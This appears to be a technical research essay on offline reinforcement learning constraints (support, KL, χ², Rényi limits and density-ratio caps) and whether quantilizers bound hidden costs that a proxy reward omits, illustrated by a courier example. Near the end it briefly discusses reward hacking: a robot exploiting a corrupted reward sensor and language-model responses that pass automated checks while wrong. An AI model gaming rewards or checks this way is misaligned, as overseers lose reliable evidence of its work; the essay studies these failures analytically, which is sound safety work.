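At λ = 0, making C a thousand times rarer among the demonstrators has no effect on how often the learned policy takes it. At λ = 0.5, the policy takes C less often when it is rarer, but if one demonstrator in a million takes C, the policy is still about 76,000 times as likely to take it as the demonstrators are. The density ratio is proportional to exp(Q/α)·μ^(λ/α − 1), so whenever λ is below α, the probability of a rare action grows by a larger factor than that of a common one with the same score.

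Raising the temperature doesn't solve this at λ = 0. A very high temperature returns the policy to μ under a KL constraint, but under the support softmax it gives every action in the support the same probability, so C gets a probability of one third.

This also affects mistakes that the proxy reward does not favour. Suppose the couriers make 1,000 different slips, each occurring once in a million times and scoring 0, the same as A. Together, these slips make up 0.1 per cent of their behaviour. At α = 1, they make up 87 per cent of the learned policy's behaviour under the support softmax, but only about 0.08 per cent under the KL constraint.

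At λ = 2, C becomes less likely than it was among the demonstrators, but so does B, and the average proxy reward falls below the demonstrators' 0.105. Han and colleagues describe large values of λ as a practical form of weighted behavioural cloning. In the limit, however, the policy always chooses the most common action instead of reproducing μ. In a state with 1,000 actions where the most common has a probability of 0.2 per cent, the policy could make that action 500 times as likely. High values of λ protect against rare harms, but they don't cap the density ratio at a fixed value.

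Han and colleagues' algorithm, ACPO, adjusts λ automatically during training to keep the average of log μ at a target level, which leaves the same room for rare actions as SPOT's average. In their experiments, λ typically rose early in training and then fell as the value estimates improved. Lowering λ at that point makes sense if the only danger is a poor estimate of reward. But a more accurate estimate of the proxy reward contains no information about harms the proxy omits, so it is not a good reason to relax the protection against them.

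### Why the strict constraint gives no cost bound

A strict support constraint does not guarantee that a policy's expected cost stays within any fixed multiple of the demonstrators' own. For any multiple K, suppose the demonstrators choose action C with probability 1/(2K), and C is the only action with a cost, which is 1. A policy that always takes C satisfies the constraint, but its expected cost is 2K times theirs. If there is a known maximum cost for any action, expected cost can't exceed it, but that is true of any policy, whether or not it satisfies the constraint.

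A policy that maximises proxy reward will reach this worst case. Mao and colleagues designed their method, STR, to move from the demonstrators' policy to the best-scoring action in the support through a series of small steps, with a limit on how far each step can move the policy. With a step size of 0.1, the KL divergence of each update is at most about 0.01. In the couriers' single decision, 100 such updates raise the probability of C from 0.001 to 0.93. Mao and colleagues prove that with exact values the policy keeps improving until it becomes the best policy in the support, which here always takes C.

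STR also guarantees "safe policy improvement", which limits how much any one update can reduce the return. "Safe" here refers to the recorded reward, so a policy can satisfy the guarantee while its hidden cost rises. The proof assumes a density-ratio cap, meaning there is a constant C (unrelated to the couriers' action) such that the learned policy visits no state-action pair more than C times as often as it appears in the data. The error term grows with √C. Mao and colleagues argue that such a constant very likely exists because the learned policy has the same support as the policy that generated the data. It does exist in a finite environment, but it can be as large as one divided by the frequency of the rarest state-action pair in the data.

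The strict constraint rules out harms that no demonstrator ever committed. *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of driving off a bridge. A driving policy confined to the support of ordinary human driving won't do that, even if a faulty value estimate makes it look attractive. A density-ratio cap also excludes such actions, since any multiple of a zero density is zero.

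The constraint tends to exclude more actions when the dataset is small, because an algorithm can only use actions that appear in its data, and a rare action may be missing by chance. C is absent from 37 per cent of datasets with 1,000 records of the couriers' state, but a dataset with 10,000 records almost certainly contains it. Collecting more demonstrations therefore weakens the strict constraint, although it normally makes imitation safer.

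### A threshold gives a bound when actions are discrete

The thresholded constraint is different. Suppose π takes only actions with μ(a) of at least ε. No action can have a probability above 1, so for every action that π takes,

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\mu(a)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

This is a density-ratio cap with ρ = 1/ε, and the quantilizer's proof then limits expected cost to 1/ε times the demonstrators' own.

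At ε = 0.01, the couriers' policy can't take C. The best remaining policy always takes B, which gives a proxy reward of 1 and an expected cost of zero. The 0.1-quantilizer has a slightly higher proxy reward, 1.04, but an expected cost of 0.01. If harmful actions are reliably rarer than useful ones, a threshold is better than a quantilizer because it removes the harmful actions.

A support constraint does not limit how often the policy takes an action that passes the threshold. If the demonstrators took C 1.1 per cent of the time, C would pass, and a policy that maximises the proxy would always take it. Expected cost would rise from 0.011 to 1, which is about 91 times the demonstrators' own. The 0.1-quantilizer would limit it to 0.11. A saboteur can also control the policy completely in a state by supplying slightly more than 1 per cent of the records for that state, although supplying slightly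 less would have no effect.

To match the quantilizer's factor of ten, the designer would need ε = 0.1. At most ten actions in any state can have a probability of 0.1 or more, and in many states none will. When a state has no such action, the thresholded constraint permits no policy unless the designer adds a fallback, such as copying the demonstrators. The quantilizer doesn't have this problem, because it can spread its probability over many rare actions without making any of them more than ten times as likely as the demonstrators did.

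ε is also usually chosen to maximise return, not to achieve a particular multiple of the demonstrators' cost. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, varied the threshold on a simulated walking task. A loose threshold let in low-probability actions with unreliable value estimates, and a tight one excluded potentially optimal actions, so they recommend a moderate setting. That is sensible for maximising return, but it could correspond to a cost multiplier of ten or ten thousand.

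Their method, OSC, also replaces the prohibition with a fixed penalty for leaving the support. In the ideal version of their objective, the policy still chooses an excluded action if its estimated value exceeds that of the best permitted action by more than the penalty. In the courier example, C scores 4 more than B, so a penalty of 3 would not stop the policy from taking C even when C is below the threshold.

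### Continuous actions and long texts

Most of these methods were developed for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the torque on a joint. For a continuous action, μ(a|s) is a probability density, or probability per unit of the quantity, which can be high even when the probability of a small range of actions is tiny.

Suppose the demonstrators choose a steering setting uniformly between 0 and 1. The density is 1 everywhere, so every setting passes any density threshold below 1. Now suppose settings within a range of width 0.001 around 0.5 cause an accident with a cost of 1. The demonstrators' expected cost is 0.001. A policy that always chooses 0.5 satisfies the threshold but has a cost of 1. If the range were a thousand times narrower, the policy would still satisfy the threshold, but its cost would be a million times the demonstrators' expected cost.

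The proof for discrete actions fails for continuous actions because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. SPOT's policy is deterministic, so it puts all its probability on a single point, where no finite density ratio exists. If the learned policy's density is at most M, a threshold of ε does bound the ratio, at M/ε. The effect of a threshold also depends on the units used for actions. Switching an angle from radians to degrees divides every density by about 57, so the same numerical threshold excludes far more actions.

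Language models choose from a discrete set of tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the bound applies to a single token. But a response may contain hundreds of tokens. If the demonstrators choose each of 200 tokens with probability one half, the complete text has a probability of about 10^−60. A useful threshold on complete texts would exclude almost every response, including nearly all harmless ones.

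Applying the threshold to each token avoids that problem but makes the bound useless. With ε = 0.01, each token can contribute a factor of up to 100, so the limit for 200 tokens is 100^200, or 10^400. The bound can fail even for short texts. A harmful instruction of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, is as rare as C. A threshold of 0.01 excludes the instruction when applied to it as a single action, but permits it when applied to each token, so the policy can produce the whole instruction every time.

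### The case for support constraints

Despite these limits, support constraints can be much better than a uniform penalty on departing from the demonstrators' behaviour. Singh and colleagues make the best case for this with a driving example. Nearly every driver stops at a red light, but only some merge onto a motorway quickly and safely, while many others hesitate or merge dangerously. The learner should copy the drivers closely at the light but copy only the good merges. A penalty with the same strength in every state can't easily do both.

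Singh and colleagues built a maze to test this. In its narrow hallways, the demonstrators always move towards the goal, because a wrong step would hit a wall. In the wide rooms, their actions vary, and 80 per cent of them lead away from the goal. The researchers compared advantage-weighted regression with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of actions that the learned policy takes more often than the demonstrators did. With both methods, policies that stayed close to the data got stuck in the rooms, and policies with weaker constraints hit walls in the hallways. The researchers tried a range of settings for each method, and none produced a policy that reached the goal.

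Singh and colleagues' method, ReDS, succeeded 80 per cent of the time. It modifies CQL by training an additional model to find actions that are common in the data but score badly, then lowering the value estimates for those actions. The learned policy can then abandon a common bad action in a room while still avoiding actions that were never demonstrated in a hallway. They describe the result as an approximate support constraint.

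They measure how uneven a problem is with a quantity called differential concentrability:

$$C_{\text{diff}}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{s_1,s_2 \sim d^\pi}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(s_1)}{\mu(s_1)}} - \sqrt{\frac{D(s_2)}{\mu(s_2)}}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Here s₁ and s₂ are two states drawn independently from those the learned policy visits, D(s) is the divergence between the learned policy and the demonstrators in state s, and μ(s) is how often the data visit that state. Suppose two states are equally common. If the divergence is 2 in both, the quantity is 0, because the policy is equally far from the demonstrators everywhere. If the divergence is 0 in the first and 2 in the second, the quantity is 2. Singh and colleagues prove that when this quantity is large, a uniform penalty must be strong to guarantee that the return won't fall much, and a strong penalty limits how much the return can improve.

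This argument is stronger against a uniform KL penalty than against a density-ratio cap. If the demonstrators choose the right action 5 per cent of the time in one of the maze's rooms, a cap of 20 permits a policy that always takes it. In the hallways, where the demonstrators always do the same thing, the cap permits no change. A cap therefore adapts somewhat to each state, although the policy can use the full factor of 20 again at every step of the route.

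Gao and colleagues use a smaller example to make the same criticism of methods that claim to constrain only support. An agent crosses a grid by moving right or down, and the demonstrators become less likely to choose the correct move as they approach the goal. With a KL-type penalty, the learned policy followed the same pattern. SPOT did well while the correct move was common, but near the goal it favoured the more common wrong move. Its penalty, −log μ, favours common actions even among those inside the support. This preference reduces return in the grid but gives some protection against a rare harmful action. OSC removes the preference by design, so it loses that protection.

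### How the methods compare on benchmarks

The most common benchmark for these methods is D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for simulated robots. In its locomotion tasks, robots run and hop, and in its AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. Scores run from roughly 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert, and papers usually report the total over several datasets.

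Singh and colleagues observed that methods that constrain the whole distribution had done better on D4RL than support methods, and suggested that this was because D4RL's demonstrators vary by a similar amount in every state. In D4RL's AntMaze data, the divergence between a learned policy and the demonstrators had a standard deviation of 2 across states, compared with 9 and 18 in two types of dataset they created for the same mazes. On the more uneven type, ReDS scored 73 in the medium maze and 53 in the large one, while CQL scored 55 and 42. On the less uneven type, CQL did better in the large maze, scoring 50 to ReDS's 45.

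BEAR, the original support method, scored 0 on all four of these datasets, so the type of constraint alone can't explain ReDS's success. But STR, another support method, did much better on D4RL's AntMaze tasks, where Mao and colleagues report a total score of 430, compared with 132 for AWAC, one of the exponential-weight methods. STR also beat AWAC at every temperature they tried on several locomotion datasets.

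More recent methods have higher scores. *PIQL* (Han, Afifi and Marot, 2026) combines STR's type of policy update with a new way of estimating values. Its experiments, like those of Han and colleagues, also used NeoRL2, a newer benchmark with tasks based on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare. The table gives total scores for three methods from 2025 and 2026, with the score of an established method from the same paper in brackets. For D4RL, this is IQL, another exponential-weight method. For NeoRL2, it is TD3+BC, which adds a cloning term to ordinary value maximisation.

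| Method | D4RL locomotion (IQL) | D4RL AntMaze (IQL) | NeoRL2 (TD3+BC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSC, thresholded support | 818.2 (692.4) | 374.3 (378.6) | not tested |
| PIQL, strict support | 738.9 (692.4) | 500.0 (378.0) | 471.9 (448.6) |
| ACPO, adjustable λ | 802.7 (692.6) | 432.0 (382.5) | 512.2 (448.6) |

The AntMaze scores are not directly comparable between rows, because PIQL used an older version of the datasets. The methods also differ from IQL in more than their constraints. Gao and colleagues provide the clearest test of the constraint alone. They used the same model to estimate the demonstrators' probabilities for both SPOT's penalty and their own, and theirs scored higher in every environment they tested. Han and colleagues compared ACPO with versions that kept λ fixed, and the adjustable version did best on all six datasets. So giving the policy more freedom within the support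 often improves return, but the strict constraint doesn't always give the highest return.

All these benchmarks score policies by their return on the task's reward. The scores assume that this reward is correct and don't measure any hidden cost. Even for the NeoRL2 task called SafetyHalfCheetah, both papers report only a single return score. It is also the only NeoRL2 task on which none of the listed methods improved on the data. The demonstrations scored 73.6, PIQL 70.7 and ACPO 67.1. If the couriers' problem were in such a benchmark, the policy that always runs through the construction site would score highest.

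## Which limits on the density ratio preserve the cost bound?

Only a cap on the density ratio keeps expected cost within a fixed multiple of the demonstrators' expected cost for every possible hidden cost. Limits on an average of the ratio, such as KL and χ² limits, allow a very rare action to become many times more likely. They can give a useful guarantee only if the designer knows something about how large the hidden costs can be.

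### Why the cap is necessary

The quantilizer's proof showed that a cap of 1/q is enough. To see that nothing looser will do, suppose a policy breaks the cap on a single action a*, so that π(a*) is greater than μ(a*)/q. Let a* cost 1/μ(a*), and let every other action cost nothing. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[c] = \mu(a^*)\cdot\frac{1}{\mu(a^*)} = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] = \frac{\pi(a^*)}{\mu(a^*)} > \frac{1}{q}.$$

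The bound fails no matter how cautious the policy is everywhere else. The failure is worse if the demonstrators never take a*, because their expected cost is then zero regardless of the cost of a*, while the policy's expected cost can be arbitrarily high. Staying inside the support is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the guarantee.

A policy's worst-case cost multiplier is its largest density ratio. Carey gives a stronger version of this result that also covers the proxy reward. For a policy inside the support, let q be the smallest value of μ(a)/π(a) among the actions it takes. There is then a hidden reward under which the demonstrators' own hidden losses stay within the agreed limit, but the policy does no better than the q-quantilizer's guarantee. The worst hidden loss is the same for both policies, because the adversary can put all the loss on the action with the largest density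 ratio. The quantilizer also earns at least as much proxy reward, because no policy with the same cap on its density ratio can put more probability on the top-scoring actions.

In the courier example, the exponential policy at β = 1 takes C, the dash through the construction site, 112 times as often as the demonstrators do. Its guarantee is therefore no better than that of a quantilizer with q = 1/112. That quantilizer takes C equally often, but otherwise takes B, the harmless quicker route, and never A, the usual one. The quantilizer's average proxy reward is 1.45, compared with 0.77 for the exponential policy.

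Skipping the top of the ranking does not improve the worst case. A policy that always takes B avoids C, but it takes B ten times as often as the demonstrators did. If B carried the hidden cost, the policy's expected cost would be ten times theirs, as it could be under the 0.1-quantilizer. Leaving out the highest-scoring actions makes sense only if the designer has reason to think that hidden costs are concentrated among them.

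Carey also points out that some popular combinations of imitation and optimisation have no guarantee. An algorithm that maximises a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrators usually settles on one action. When actions are continuous, the density ratio is then not finite, so the possible loss is unlimited. The similarity term makes the chosen action more typical, but the policy must still be random to keep the density ratio under a cap.

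In these proofs, the cost is chosen after the policy is known. This is a reasonable assumption when a saboteur designs demonstrations to exploit a particular courier. Even without a saboteur, reward weighting favours high-scoring actions whose costs the proxy ignores. Most accidents are not designed to exploit a particular courier, however, and a designer who can rule out the most extreme costs may not need the cap.

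### How far a rare event can grow under weaker limits

The Rényi divergences, a family of measures with an adjustable order α greater than 1, connect the KL divergence to the cap:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\mu) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log \sum_a \pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\right)^{\alpha-1}.$$

The Rényi divergence of order α gives more weight to large density ratios as α increases. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) proves that the divergence never falls as α rises, so the same numerical limit is stricter at a higher order.

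The paper is about protecting personal data, but its mathematics applies directly here. Standard differential privacy requires that adding or removing one person's record can't multiply any output's probability by more than a fixed factor. This is a density-ratio cap, with the two versions of the dataset in place of the demonstrators and the learned policy. The paper studies how much protection remains when a Rényi limit replaces the cap.

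Let E be any event, such as "the policy does something harmful", and let ε be its probability under the demonstrators. (This ε is unrelated to the threshold in a support constraint.) The bound comes from Hölder's inequality, which limits the sum of a product by the sizes of its two factors. Splitting π(a) into π(a)·μ(a)^(−(α−1)/α) and μ(a)^((α−1)/α) gives

$$\pi(E) \;\le\; \Big(\sum_a \pi(a)^{\alpha}\mu(a)^{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}\,\varepsilon^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha} \;=\; \big(\varepsilon\, e^{D_\alpha}\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

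With an infinite order, the exponent is 1 and the event can become at most e^D times as likely, which is the cap. At any finite order, the exponent is below 1. Raising a tiny probability to such a power makes it much larger, so the bound allows the rarest events the largest relative increase.

For the χ² divergence there is a slightly tighter version. The increase π(E) − μ(E) is the average, under the demonstrators, of the density ratio minus one, counted only when E happens. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is Hölder's inequality at α = 2, then gives

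$$\pi(E) \;\le\; \varepsilon + \sqrt{\chi^2\,\varepsilon}.$$

The couriers' exponential policy at β = 1 nearly reaches this limit. Its χ² divergence is 12.6, so the bound on the probability of C is 0.113, and the actual probability is 0.112.

The table shows how likely a rare event can become under each limit when every divergence is at most log 10, or about 2.3. At order 2 this corresponds to a χ² divergence of 9. A 0.1-quantilizer with no straddling action meets every limit with equality, because its density ratio is 10 on every action it takes. The probabilities in the table differ because of the other policies each limit allows.

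| Limit | Event the demonstrators cause once in a million times | Event they cause once in a billion times |
|---|---|---|
| Support only | 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Rényi, order 2 (χ²) | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| Rényi, order 10 | 0.00003 | 0.00000006 |
| Density-ratio cap | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |

If the event becomes a thousand times rarer, the maximum probability the cap allows for it also falls by a factor of a thousand. That maximum falls by a factor of about 32 under the order-2 limit, and by only about a third under the KL limit. A KL limit that looks equivalent to a cap of ten can therefore allow a one-in-a-million event to happen a fifth of the time.

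Even a strict Rényi limit can let rare events become several times more likely. *Renyi Differential Privacy* gives the example of a limit of 0.1 at order 10. An event with a probability of one half can rise to 0.586, an increase of 17 per cent. A one-in-a-thousand event can roughly double in probability, and a one-in-a-million event can become 4.4 times as likely. A cap of 0.1 on the log density ratio would limit the increase to 10.5 per cent for every event. The paper notes that someone relying on the Rényi limit has to estimate the baseline risk before deciding whether the increase is tolerable. When costs are hidden, the designer may not know which event's risk to estimate.

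A limit on χ² makes large density ratios uncommon. If χ² is 9, the density ratio averages 10 over the actions the policy takes, so by Markov's inequality at most 1 per cent of those actions can have a ratio above 1,000. Expected cost is then at most 1,000 times the demonstrators' expected cost, plus 1 per cent of the largest possible cost. This might be acceptable for a minor harm, but if the largest possible cost is a death, the 1 per cent term matters most.

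### What each limit assumes about the cost

Hölder's inequality also bounds expected cost directly. For any order α above 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \;\le\; e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha/\alpha}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[c^{\,\alpha/(\alpha-1)}\big]\Big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

The first factor depends only on how far the policy has moved from the demonstrators, and the second only on the demonstrators' costs. When the order α is infinite, the second factor is their average cost, and the formula is the quantilizer's bound. When α is 2, the bound is the square root of the product of 1 + χ² and the demonstrators' average squared cost. As α falls towards 1, the power on c grows without limit, and the second factor approaches the demonstrators' largest cost.

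A KL limit does somewhat better than that last case. For any positive number t, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) + \log \mathbb{E}_\mu[e^{tc}]}{t}.$$

This is useful if the average of e^(tc) is moderate. That requires either a known maximum cost or light tails, meaning that the demonstrators incur larger costs exponentially less often.

Two harms with the same expected cost show why the assumption matters. Suppose the demonstrators cause either a harm of size 1 once in a thousand times or a harm of size 1,000 once in a million times. Their expected cost is 0.001 in both cases, so capping the density ratio at ten limits the policy's expected cost to 0.01. The average squared cost is 0.001 for the small harm but 1 for the large one, so a χ² divergence of 9 limits the policy's expected cost to 0.1 with the small harm and about 3.2 with the large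 one. The second limit is more than 3,000 times the demonstrators' expected cost, and a policy can come close to it by causing the large harm three times in a thousand.

The average squared cost is also harder to estimate. If a designer inspects 10,000 demonstrations, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them contains the larger harm. Missing it lowers the estimated average cost by 0.001 and the estimated average squared cost by 1. This makes the guaranteed bound too low by 0.01 under the cap, but possibly by more than 3 under the χ² limit.

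The χ² divergence suits a different problem very well. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied language models that generate several responses and use a reward model, a network trained to predict quality, to choose among them. They measured the reward model's average squared error over the base model's responses. It is reasonable to assume that this error is small, because developers can reduce it directly by training the reward model on such responses.

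Huang and colleagues compare the chosen response with those of some better policy. They define that policy's coverage, K, as its average density ratio relative to the base model, which equals 1 + χ² in the terms used here. If the root-mean-square error is e, no selection method can guarantee a gap in true quality smaller than about e√K/4. A χ² penalty of the right strength achieves this limit up to a constant factor. They cite earlier work showing that a KL penalty can fail to do so at every strength.

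Best-of-N sampling, the usual method, generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. It can also fall short, with a loss that shrinks only as e^(2/3), where e is the error. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 would then lower quality by about 0.01 instead of 0.001. Best-of-N achieves the better rate, a loss proportional to e, if the comparison policy has a small maximum density ratio, not just a small average one.

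These results don't weaken the case for a cap against hidden harms. Huang and colleagues study how close a method can get to the best available quality when the average squared error is known to be small, but a few enormous hidden costs can make that average useless.

Another guarantee comes from counting the states where the reward is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered agents whose observed reward is false in some states. In one example, water from a shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reading for as long as the robot stands there. They reject the assumption that observed and true rewards always differ by only a small amount, since it fails in all their examples. They also prove that without assumptions about the errors, every policy's worst-case regret (its shortfall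 from the best policy) is at least half that of the worst policy.

Everitt and colleagues instead limit the number of corrupt states. Suppose there are 1,000 risky states, at least 500 of them have a true reward of at least one half, and at most ten are corrupt. An agent that maximises observed reward may go straight to a corrupt state and stay there. If it instead picks at random from the states with an observed reward of at least one half, it lands in a corrupt one at most 2 per cent of the time. They conclude that quantilising helps when high-reward states far outnumber corrupt ones. This protection comes from spreading probability over many states and requires nothing of the demonstrators. But it gives every corrupt state equal weight, so it is weak against a single catastrophic one.

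### The best policy under each limit

Each limit also has its own best policy, meaning the one that earns the most proxy reward while satisfying it. Setting the derivative of the reward to zero under a Rényi limit of order α, as in the derivation of the exponential weight, gives

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} \;=\; b\,\big[\max(0,\; r(a)-\lambda)\big]^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where the constants b and λ make the policy meet the limit and the probabilities add up to one. At order 2 the density ratio is a truncated line. It is zero for rewards below λ and rises in proportion to reward above it. At higher orders the rising part flattens into a root, and at infinite order it is completely flat, which gives the quantilizer's step. As α approaches 1, the curve steepens into the exponential. With only a support constraint, all the probability goes to the best action in the support.

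The shape of the weighting function determines how much a very high score counts. With the step, an action already in the top slice gets no extra weight for a higher score. With the line, its weight rises in proportion to the score, and with the exponential, each extra unit of reward multiplies its weight by the same factor. The first three courier policies in the next table have the same average proxy reward.

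| Limit | Density ratio as reward rises | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C (= expected cost) | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Step | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.04 |
| χ² | Truncated line | 0.125 | 0.834 | 0.041 | 1.04 |
| KL | Exponential | 0.626 | 0.208 | 0.166 | 1.04 |
| Support | All on the best action | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The exponential policy gets most of its reward from C, while the other two get most of theirs from B. Suppose a timing fault records C's reward as 50 instead of 5, and the settings stay the same. The quantilizer's behaviour doesn't change, but the probability of C rises to 0.41 under the truncated line and to almost exactly 1 under the exponential.

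A fixed χ² penalty is safer than a fixed χ² limit because it also caps the density ratio. Huang and colleagues penalize the reward by β times the χ² divergence, which they define with a factor of ½. The best policy then has a density ratio of max(0, (r − λ)/β), where r is the reward and λ is a constant that makes the ratios average 1 under the demonstrators. This means λ can't be lower than the demonstrators' average reward minus β, so if rewards span a range R, no density ratio can exceed 1 + R/β. With a KL penalty, the cap is exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the cap is 21 with the χ² penalty and 485 million with the KL penalty.

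So a designer can get the quantilizer's guarantee from a χ² penalty by choosing β according to the range of rewards. As with the exponential, this can leave some of the allowance unused. If the couriers' designer sets β so that C becomes exactly ten times as likely, the truncated line gives an average reward of 0.31. The exponential gives 0.20 under the same condition, and the quantilizer gives 1.04.

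Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that how rewards are distributed for each prompt should determine the choice between the exponential and the line. They use the orders between 1 and 2 to move gradually between them. When many responses score close to the maximum, which they call a heavy tail, they favour the line, because the reward model's errors among the top scores can then do the most damage. When high scores are very rare, they favour the exponential, because a gentler rule would seldom select the few excellent responses.

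Hsu and colleagues tested this on two mathematics benchmarks and a set of multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,024 candidate responses per prompt. Under best-of-N and exponential weighting, accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, although the reward model's scores kept rising. Under the line, accuracy stopped improving early. Their adaptive method reached a higher peak accuracy than the line and avoided the later decline.

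The rule works poorly for rare hidden harms. Only one courier action in a thousand scores highly, so the tail is light by the rule's definition, and the theory implies that we should use exponential weighting. That weighting would be appropriate if C were an excellent new route, but the distribution of scores would be the same if C were dangerous. No rule based only on scores can determine which weighting is appropriate.

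### When the hidden reward can be positive

The quantilizer loses its advantage when the proxy may omit benefits as well as harms, and Carey's proofs explain why.

Suppose the usual route, A, has a hidden benefit of 1, perhaps because couriers who take it also collect returned parcels, and B has a hidden cost of 8.99. The demonstrators' hidden benefits and costs then cancel exactly. The 0.1-quantilizer drops A and takes B 99 per cent of the time, for an average hidden cost of 8.9. If the benefit and the cost were both a thousand times larger, the demonstrators' average would still be zero, and the quantilizer's average hidden cost would be 8,900.

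The same construction works against any policy that differs from the demonstrators', because such a policy must take some action more often than they do and another less often. An adversary can assign a huge loss to the first action and a matching gain to the second, so only exact imitation keeps a guarantee when losses and gains are both unlimited. If the gains have a known upper limit, the quantilizer's guarantee holds again in the weaker form given earlier.

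In the remaining case, hidden losses can't exceed some amount c, but hidden gains can be any size. A pure optimiser is guaranteed at least the highest proxy reward minus c. Imitation is guaranteed at least the demonstrators' average proxy reward minus their average hidden loss.

A quantilizer does badly here because it drops some actions. An adversary can give every action the quantilizer takes a hidden loss of c, and offset these losses in the demonstrators' average by making the dropped actions beneficial. The quantilizer then has the same hidden loss as the optimiser but a lower proxy reward. If c is 2 and the demonstrators' average hidden loss is zero, the guarantees in the couriers example are 3 for the optimiser, 0.105 for imitation and −0.96 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

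As printed, Carey's theorem states that in this case no strategy can guarantee more than either alternative, which would mean that none could beat even the worse one. The proof shows only that no strategy can guarantee more than the better one. It splits any policy into a share that copies the demonstrators and a remainder that an adversary can make lose c on every action. The policy's guarantee is then at most a weighted average of the imitator's and the optimiser's.

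Designers can reduce the problem by adding the benefits they know about to the proxy reward. In the example, counting collected parcels in the couriers' score would remove the hidden gain from A. B's hidden cost would then raise the demonstrators' average hidden cost from zero to 0.899, and the quantilizer's loss of 8.9 would be within the bound of ten times that average.

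## Does a KL limit protect against rare, costly actions?

A KL limit gives some protection, but it barely improves as the action gets rarer. Even a strict-looking budget of 0.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural) allows an action that the demonstrators take once in a billion times to occur about seven times in a thousand. The protection is stronger when the proxy reward is bounded and the designer fixes the temperature in advance, because the ideal policy then also obeys a density-ratio cap.

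### How a small average can hide a large ratio

Each action contributes π(a)·log(π(a)/μ(a)) to the KL divergence. The logarithm reduces a ratio of 10,000 to 9.2, and multiplying by π(a) reduces it further if the policy still takes the action only occasionally. Suppose a policy raises an action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred and keeps all other actions in the same proportions as the demonstrators. The density ratio for that action is 10,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08.

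To find the general limit, we sort all actions into two groups, a harmful event E and everything else. Let ε be the probability of E under the demonstrators and p its probability under the learned policy. Merging actions into groups can never increase a KL divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) \;\ge\; p\log\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The terms p log p and (1−p) log(1−p) add up to at least −log 2, and the term containing 1−ε only helps. Dropping it and rearranging gives

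$$p \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)+\log 2}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The allowed probability therefore shrinks only as 1/log(1/ε). A policy that raises the probability of E to p and keeps all other proportions unchanged turns the first inequality into an equality, so solving it for p gives the exact maximum.

| How often the demonstrators cause the event | Maximum with KL of 0.1 | Maximum with KL of 0.5 | Maximum with a density-ratio cap of 10 |
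|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a thousand times | 0.037 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Once in a million | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.00001 |
| Once in a billion | 0.0068 | 0.031 | 0.00000001 |
| Once in a trillion | 0.0047 | 0.022 | 0.00000000001 |

If an event has a one-in-a-billion chance for the demonstrators and a cost of a billion, their expected cost is 1, but a policy within the KL limit of 0.1 can have an expected cost of 6.8 million.

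A much smaller KL limit could restrict rare events as tightly as the cap does, but it would leave almost no room for improvement on common ones. To hold a one-in-a-million event to ten times its original probability, the KL divergence must stay below about 0.000014. In the courier example, that limit would let the probability of B, the harmless quicker route, rise from 0.1 to only 0.1016.

### KL divergence does not rank policies by safety

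The exponential policy at β = 1 is much closer to the demonstrators in KL divergence than the 0.1-quantilizer is, but it takes C, the costly dash through the construction site, far more often. We can see why by splitting each divergence into the contributions from each action.

| Policy | From A | From B | From C | KL divergence | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 1 | −0.19 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.112 |
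| 0.1-quantilizer | 0 | 2.27 | 0.02 | 2.29 | 0.01 |
| Always B | 0 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |

Nearly all of the quantilizer's divergence comes from switching to B, which harms nobody. The exponential policy mostly chooses A, the usual route, so its divergence stays low despite the large increase in the probability of C. A limit of 1 nat would accept this policy and reject the two safer ones.

No measure of distance from the demonstrators can distinguish a good change from a bad one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) makes this precise for language models that learn from automated checks, such as software tests. In the paper, a hack is a response that passes the check but is wrong. Suppose we swap the labels, so that the hacks become correct and the correct responses become hacks. The check returns the same results, so training is identical in both cases. An update that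 makes hacks rarer in one case makes correct responses rarer in the other. So no KL penalty can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers. The same argument applies to a density-ratio cap, which limits how much harm can grow but doesn't guarantee that it will shrink.

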